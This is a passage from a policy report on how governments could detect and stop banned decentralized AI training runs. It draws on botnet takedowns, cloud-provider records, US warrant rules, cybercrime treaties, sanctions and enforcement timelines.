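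Monitoring power draw would also be of little use for finding small nodes. On a single A100 chip, the researchers found that the training cycle changed the draw by only a few watts out of about 370. Their method needs at least two readings a second, far more than an ordinary household meter provides.

Inspectors could use these methods to check what known chips are doing. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, scanning all 100 million lines in a country would wrongly flag three million of them, but checking 1,000 registered sites would lead to only about 30 extra inspections.

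### What cloud companies can see

Contributors who rent chips leave much fuller records than those who own them. According to Seferis and Fist (2026), *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cloud companies already record a customer's name, billing address, payment card and internet addresses, as well as which chips the customer rented and for how long. They also measure energy use, traffic between the rented machines and data going in and out, and some record how busy each chip is. They don't normally collect the customer's code or training data.

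Seferis and Fist propose that a company check these records against thresholds for a job's total computation, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. The company would classify a job that exceeded all three as training, and one that exceeded only one or two as possible training that needs a closer look. Heim, Fist and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), would also ask customers to declare what they are running, and would follow up when the classification is uncertain. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues' *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still treated it as an open question whether such general records allow reliable classification.

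If a customer splits a job among several cloud companies, none of them can see the total. Suppose a run uses 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, and five companies each host a fifth of it. Each company sees 3×10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Seferis and Fist compare this to splitting a large bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid a report. They propose that cloud companies report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which could add them up. To protect privacy, the reports could use customer identifiers instead of legal names.

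The central body would still have to know which jobs belonged together. Charles Parks had five accounts with one provider, which failed to connect them in time, and matching accounts across companies would be harder. Ansari describes checks modeled on banking, in which a cloud company would find out who ultimately owns a business customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. The company could also keep a running total of each customer's chip hours and raise a warning well before the legal threshold, without looking at any code. But if companies don't share their records, a customer whom one of them refuses can go to another.

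Seferis and Fist think their method would also catch low-communication training, because the nodes still have to exchange large updates at regular intervals. They expect it to fail only if nodes can train with almost no contact. The traffic in Covenant-72B supports their view, since each node probably downloaded more than two terabytes a day.

The small size of individual jobs is a bigger problem. The proposed limit is about 10^24 operations for a single job, but an average node's share of Covenant-72B was about 3×10^22, some 35 times lower. False alarms are tolerable under the proposal because so few companies can afford to train a leading model. A limit low enough to catch small nodes would apply to many more customers, most of them doing something permitted, so inspectors would again have a long list of false alarms.

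Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with split training runs. They also thought such runs were hard to detect unless cloud companies shared information.

### From the network to the people behind it

It is easy to identify who runs today's open projects, since Covenant AI and Pluralis published their work under their own names. The organizers of a banned run would presumably stay anonymous, as botnet operators do, and investigators would look for the kinds of traces those operators leave.

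Botnet customers pay the operator, so investigators can sometimes find the operator by tracing those payments. But public cryptocurrency records show account numbers instead of names. Avast could see how much one of Retadup's mining accounts had earned without learning who owned it. To identify an account's owner, investigators usually need help from an exchange or another company that knows its customer.

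In a run like Covenant-72B, the payments go to the contributors. The Bittensor network itself issued the tokens they received, so tracing those tokens could identify people who supplied chips without leading to an organizer's bank account. Unpaid volunteers would leave no payments to trace.

Chip purchases would reveal more if the organizers supplied the hardware, because large orders leave invoices and delivery records. These records identify the buyer but do not prove what the chips are doing. In the NetNut case, a control domain's former ownership was weaker evidence than the customer traffic researchers saw leaving infected devices. An invoice for AI chips would likewise need supporting evidence from the training software, the network traffic or a witness.

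Operators also give themselves away, as Ho Jun Jia did with a user name and Raptor Train's operators did with a brand name. Such mistakes become more likely the longer an operation lasts. Raptor Train had been running for four years when the FBI named the company behind it, whereas Covenant-72B took about 80 days to train. Investigators might therefore identify the organizers of a banned run only after it had finished. Prosecutors could still charge the organizers, but other people might already have copies of the model.

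Finding one contributor to a training run could help the police more than finding thousands of infected routers. The owner of a hijacked router usually knows nothing about the botnet's operator, while a contributor knows where the software came from and how the organizers recruited and paid people, and may be willing to talk for a lighter penalty. Employees may know even more, which is why Rahman favors rewards for whistleblowers. But a contributor might know the organizers only by their screen names, which the police would still have to connect to real people.

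## Legal authority, cross-border cooperation and safe havens: what carries over

Investigators who had found a banned training run and identified its organizers would still need legal authority to stop it, and help from other governments if some of the nodes were abroad. Police usually had that authority against botnets, because breaking into computers is a crime in most countries. A government that banned some AI training would first have to give investigators that authority, and other countries might not treat the training as a crime.

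### What takedowns removed and what came back

The table compares seven operations against botnets, booters and proxy networks.

| Operation | What defenders cut off or cleaned | Action against operators | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Computed domain names | Author never publicly identified by mid-2010 | Operator gave up, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later |
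| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Peer lists and domain names | Indictment, no arrest | Defenders were still intercepting connections months later |
| Emotet, 2021 | Servers and malware on computers | Police identified two participants | Operators rebuilt it after ten months |
| Booters, December 2022 | 49 domains | Six people charged, one arrested | 25 of 48 sites returned, and attacks recovered after about six weeks |
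| KV-botnet, 2023–24 | Malware on American routers | None announced | Main cluster largely defunct, but its sister cluster grew |
| 911 S5, 2024 | Domains, servers and money | Alleged administrator arrested | Customers could switch to rival services |
| Raptor Train, 2024 | Servers and malware on devices | Company named and later sanctioned, no arrests announced | Operators abandoned it |

Whether a network stayed down seems to have depended more on whether its operators had time to rebuild out of sight than on whether they were arrested. Emotet's operators had that time. Raptor Train's did not, and they gave up while still free, as Conficker's operators also did. Several booter administrators whom Polish police arrested in 2025 had reopened their services after earlier seizures.

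### American court orders since Coreflood

The Coreflood program stole banking passwords by recording what people typed. It had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. In April 2011 the department sued 13 unidentified people for fraud and illegal interception, and seized five command servers and 29 domain names. A judge also let the government run substitute servers, which answered infected computers in the United States with a command to stop the malware. An FBI official called these actions "the first of their kind in the United States".

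The order was narrow. Coreflood started again whenever a computer restarted, so the servers had to keep repeating the command to stop it. Owners could opt out, and the FBI planned to uninstall Coreflood only for identified victims who consented in writing.

Within ten days, daily contacts from computers infected with Coreflood had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The government presented the difference as evidence that the order worked, but contacts also fell sharply abroad, where the order didn't apply. The loss of the command servers may have mattered more than the stop command, because it kept Coreflood from updating itself anywhere and so let antivirus companies catch up with it. Estonia also seized several older servers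 at the Americans' request.

Two statutes let federal prosecutors seek court orders against botnets, one covering certain kinds of fraud and the other unlawful interception of communications. Prosecutors used both against GameOver Zeus in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), and the US Department of Justice invoked the same powers against Dridex. Training a model on one's own chips involves neither fraud nor interception, so Congress would have to give prosecutors a new power to seek orders against people who do it.

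Judges would probably also hear more opposition in training cases. When the government asked to extend the first Coreflood order, none of the defendants had come to court to dispute it. The organizers of an open training project are identifiable and could hire lawyers, who might argue that the ban itself was unlawful.

Companies can sue too, as Microsoft did in 2020 when it obtained an injunction against TrickBot using the federal hacking statute, intellectual property law and several tort claims. If a training group deceived a cloud company, the company could perhaps sue in a similar way. But it is hard to see which company could claim an injury from volunteers training a model on their own machines.

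### Rule 41 and the willing contributor

An American search warrant normally comes from a judge in the federal district where the property is. In 2013 the Justice Department complained that a large botnet could require simultaneous warrants in all 94 districts. In December 2016, an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure let one judge approve remote searches across the country in two situations. One clause covers computers whose location has been "concealed through technological means". The other covers hacking investigations in which the computers "have been damaged without authorization" and are in five or more districts.

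The FBI used the multi-district clause against a later version of Kelihos, giving infected computers new routing information so that they would contact only a sinkhole. It also used the clause against Cyclops Blink, a botnet that Russian military intelligence allegedly controlled. The FBI removed malware from the small group of devices that relayed commands, which stopped commands from reaching thousands of other infected devices without the FBI having to access them. Removing a training network's coordinator could have a similar effect, at least until the organizers replaced it.

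The multi-district clause almost certainly does not cover a contributor who joined willingly. A committee note in the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* amendment defines "damage" as the hacking statute does, as impairment of data, a program or a system. Someone who installs training software has authorized it, and the computer still works as its owner wants. Even if the training were banned, the computer would not be damaged. The clause could apply if a group trained on hijacked machines.

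The clause on concealed locations isn't limited to hacking cases. If unlicensed training became a crime, a judge might use the clause to approve a remote search of a node hidden behind a VPN or Tor. Prosecutors would then have to show that they had authority to stop the training as well as observe it. In the Cyclops Blink case, they argued that agents could seize the malware by removing it because it was an instrument of the crime. They could make the same argument about training software.

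Prosecutors could use ordinary warrants to have agents seize nodes at known addresses. Getting a warrant in every district would be slow for a botnet of 100,000 computers, but only about 24 nodes submitted updates in an average round of training Covenant-72B. Even if all of them had been in the United States, prosecutors could have obtained the necessary warrants.

### The objections to remote searches

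Civil-liberties groups opposed the change to Rule 41. The US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the place police will search, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) argued that the new rule violated this requirement. The ACLU asked the judges' rule-making committee to reject the proposal and leave the matter to Congress. The ACLU also objected that one warrant could cover many computers without probable cause to suspect their owners.

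The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* lists further complaints about the amendment. Critics said prosecutors could choose the district with the most sympathetic judge, who would hear only the government's side. They also said that software police sent to a computer could damage it or spread to others, and that officers would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to tell owners about a search. The committee replied that the amendment concerns which judge may issue a warrant, and that courts would settle the constitutional questions case by case. The US Department of Justice rejected the complaint that an "obscure committee" had made the change, noting that the Supreme Court had adopted it after public consultation.

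Orin Kerr, a law professor who voted for the amendment, nonetheless told the Associated Press in *New rules on warrants for online devices divide officials* (2016) that Congress should hold hearings on how the government should respond when it knows of thousands of hijacked computers.

The objection about probable cause would be more serious for AI training. In a botnet case, the FBI can identify an infected device by its response to the malware's own commands, and the owner is a victim who loses nothing by the cleanup. A contributor to a banned run would be a suspect, and agents might search the rest of the computer too. The evidence might also be much weaker. If investigators relied on flow records alone, perhaps only 1% of the flagged households would have a training node. Probable cause doesn't require a suspicion to be more likely true than false, but a 1% chance would surely be too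 low.

### How countries help one another

An American warrant does not give the FBI authority in another country. Police who find a server abroad usually rely on a treaty, most often the Budapest Convention of 2001. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026, but Russia and China have not joined.

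The Budapest Convention (text at lagen.nu) requires members to outlaw acts such as breaking into computers. Each member also keeps a 24-hour contact point, which police in other member countries can ask to have data on a server preserved before the operator deletes it. The data must stay available for at least 60 days so that police have time to send a formal request for mutual legal assistance. They can obtain most of the data only through such a request, and the country receiving it may refuse if it considers the offense political or thinks helping would harm its security or other essential interests. Eurojust's *The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and cross-border access to electronic evidence* (2024) notes that the members' committee has issued non-binding guidance on applying the treaty to botnets.

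The treaty's Second Protocol would let police send some requests directly to a foreign internet company or domain registrar. By June 2026, only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, although 48 other countries had signed it.

Europol's Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce brings together cybercrime officers from several countries in The Hague, where they choose targets and plan joint operations. They can share leads without waiting for a formal request, but arrests and seizures still depend on each country's police and law.

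The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in 2024, after Russia proposed one. Ninety-six countries have signed it, but only three have ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have signed, but the United States has not.

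The UN convention could eventually create a formal channel to countries outside the Budapest system. But Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia intends to ratify it with reservations. The Russian Embassy in Bangladesh describes a Russian draft law that would regulate how providers preserve data for foreign authorities but bar them from answering requests sent directly from abroad. Countries could also refuse requests under the convention on grounds of sovereignty or security.

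### When only one country bans the training

Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries. The treaty texts compiled by the Cross-Border Data Forum (2025) show that the countries can name the offense differently as long as both punish the underlying conduct. Computer intrusion rarely fails this test. But no country in the cases above had a law against unlicensed AI training, so the first government to pass one might find that no other country could extradite the organizers.

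The Budapest Convention's extradition rules cover only the offenses it lists, and only if both countries can punish them with at least a year in prison. Unlicensed training is not on the list. The treaty's evidence rules are broader. Members can request electronic evidence of any crime, but the country receiving the request may refuse to hand it over unless the conduct is a crime there too. That country generally has to preserve the data even if the conduct is legal there, though some members have reserved the right to refuse. Investigators might therefore get a foreign cloud company to keep a training group's records without ever being allowed to read them.

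Prosecutors could look for another offense that both countries recognize. Charles Parks mined cryptocurrency, which was legal, but went to prison for defrauding the cloud companies whose computers he used. An organizer who lied to a cloud company, smuggled chips or broke into other people's machines could face similar charges. But this approach wouldn't help against a group that paid its bills and used its own equipment.

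Governments could also add an offense to a treaty. Several have already proposed additions to the UN convention, which has not yet taken effect. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes two proposals that mention AI. China wants to outlaw using AI to deliberately spread false information, and Russia's longer list includes the criminal use of AI. Neither proposal would make training a model a crime, because both concern what people do with AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint about new offenses, which suggests that even a narrow rule on training would take years to negotiate.

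Few countries are safe havens for botnets. But if only one country banned AI training, nearly every other country would immediately become a haven, without deciding to protect anyone.

### Why governments shelter botnet operators

A government has little to gain from prosecuting someone whose victims are all abroad. Some operators seem to exploit this by sparing their own country, which may be why Conficker's first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard. Governments may also want the operators' skills. The FBI believes China paid the group behind PlugX, and Raptor Train's operator was a publicly traded company that sold access to hacked devices.

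The law can protect an operator even when the government has no motive to do so. Many countries do not extradite their own citizens. The Budapest Convention and the UN convention both require such a country, if asked, to pass the case to its own prosecutors. But those prosecutors decide as they would in any domestic case, so they can drop it. Russia is not yet a party to either convention, and GameOver Zeus's alleged administrator has stayed there.

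Protection can end, however. Police raided the people behind the Dyre bank-fraud program in Moscow in November 2015. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of the REvil ransomware group and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and relations with Washington collapsed. Two cases do not establish a rule, but an operator's safety in a haven evidently depends on politics that can change quickly.

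### Sanctions on hosting companies

When governments can't arrest operators, they sometimes sanction the companies that rent them servers. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a Russian bulletproof host, on 1 July 2025 (*Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, 2025). That November, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land, and three of its leaders, according to the Associated Press (*New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations*, 2025). The Australian Federal Police (2025) said two of these men had provided services to criminals for ten years.

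The November sanctions also covered Hypercore, which American officials described as a front for Aeza. Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups* reports that Aeza was accused of rebranding and moving its infrastructure through such companies. If so, it found a way around the first sanctions in less than five months. An official quoted in the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) expected the measures to make it harder for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them. But the announcements contain no figures on lost customers or reduced attacks, so we can't tell how much the sanctions achieved.

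Sanctions could hurt a company that hosted banned training more than they hurt Aeza. Aeza's customers need ordinary servers, which a front company can rent almost anywhere. A host for AI training would have to keep buying specialized chips from a few manufacturers to keep up. It could still buy them through front companies, but each large order would give investigators another chance to find out who was behind those companies.

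### Would a country shelter banned training?

Governments benefit only indirectly from most criminal botnets, but they might want a trained model to help their companies, armed forces or intelligence services. This gives them a stronger reason to shelter a training group, and perhaps to supply it with electricity and chips.

Few countries can make advanced chips, and the others depend on imports that foreign governments can restrict. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because low-communication training changes how groups can use chips without reducing how many they need. But controls would have to be very tight to stop a run just above the European threshold. Covenant-72B's nodes could have reached that threshold in 80 days with about 2,900 B200 chips, roughly 0.04% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

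Bank fraud committed with botnets mostly harms people outside the country that shelters the operators, but a model dangerous enough to justify an international ban could also harm people in the country where it was trained. This could make governments more willing to cooperate than they have been on botnets, provided they agree about the danger. A government that thought the risk was exaggerated, or feared that a rival was training in secret, would see mainly the benefits of allowing the training. Even a willing government could fail to enforce a ban, as China did with cryptocurrency mining.

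### Weeks to train, months to investigate

Courts can act fast. The judge in the Coreflood case issued the first order one day after prosecutors asked for it. But investigations and requests for help from other countries take much longer and could easily outlast a training run.

| Activity | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Training Pluralis-8B | 40 days |
| Training Covenant-72B | 80 days |
| Getting subscriber details through another government under the Second Protocol | Up to 65 days |
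| Getting traffic records in the same way | Up to 90 days |
| Retadup, from close monitoring to takedown | 4 months |
| Raptor Train, from discovery to takedown | Over a year |
| Emotet investigation | 2 years |

The two figures for the Second Protocol are the sums of its deadlines. The other government has 45 days to contact the company, which then has 20 or 45 days to respond. An emergency request could be quicker, but the deadlines start only when the request is complete. If police had discovered Covenant-72B on its first day and needed traffic records from abroad, the records could have arrived after training had ended.

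Larger runs might take longer. Robi Rahman's simulation allowed a developer up to two years, which would leave time for an investigation like the one into Raptor Train. Governments could also prepare by registering chips, agreeing on a contact in each country and making unlicensed training an offense in all of them, though a group planning a short run could prepare too.

### Copies that survive a takedown

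The FBI made its interventions against Coreflood and KV-botnet easy for owners to undo. Police could similarly pause the software on training nodes without touching the files. If a court later found the training run legal, contributors could resume it with little loss.

The same files would also let a guilty group continue. Covenant-72B's weights take up about 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on a portable drive. Over a 500-megabit-per-second connection, someone could send them to another country in less than 40 minutes. Police would have to find every copy to erase the group's progress, and a copy in a country that allowed the training would be out of their reach.

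Delaying a training group also achieves less than delaying Emotet did, because Emotet's operators lost income while they rebuilt. A training group may lose little by waiting, since better methods keep reducing the computation it needs. If that amount falls by a factor of three each year, as one estimate in MIRI's draft agreement suggests, a group that lost everything and started again ten months later would need about 40% of the original computation.

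Once a group publishes the finished weights, no court can recall the copies that others have downloaded. Governments could still limit how widely people use a large model because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, running one for many users takes specialized chips, usually in central data centers, where authorities can intervene. But a small group can run a model the size of Covenant-72B for itself on a single server, and developers are working on ways to run models across many people's machines.
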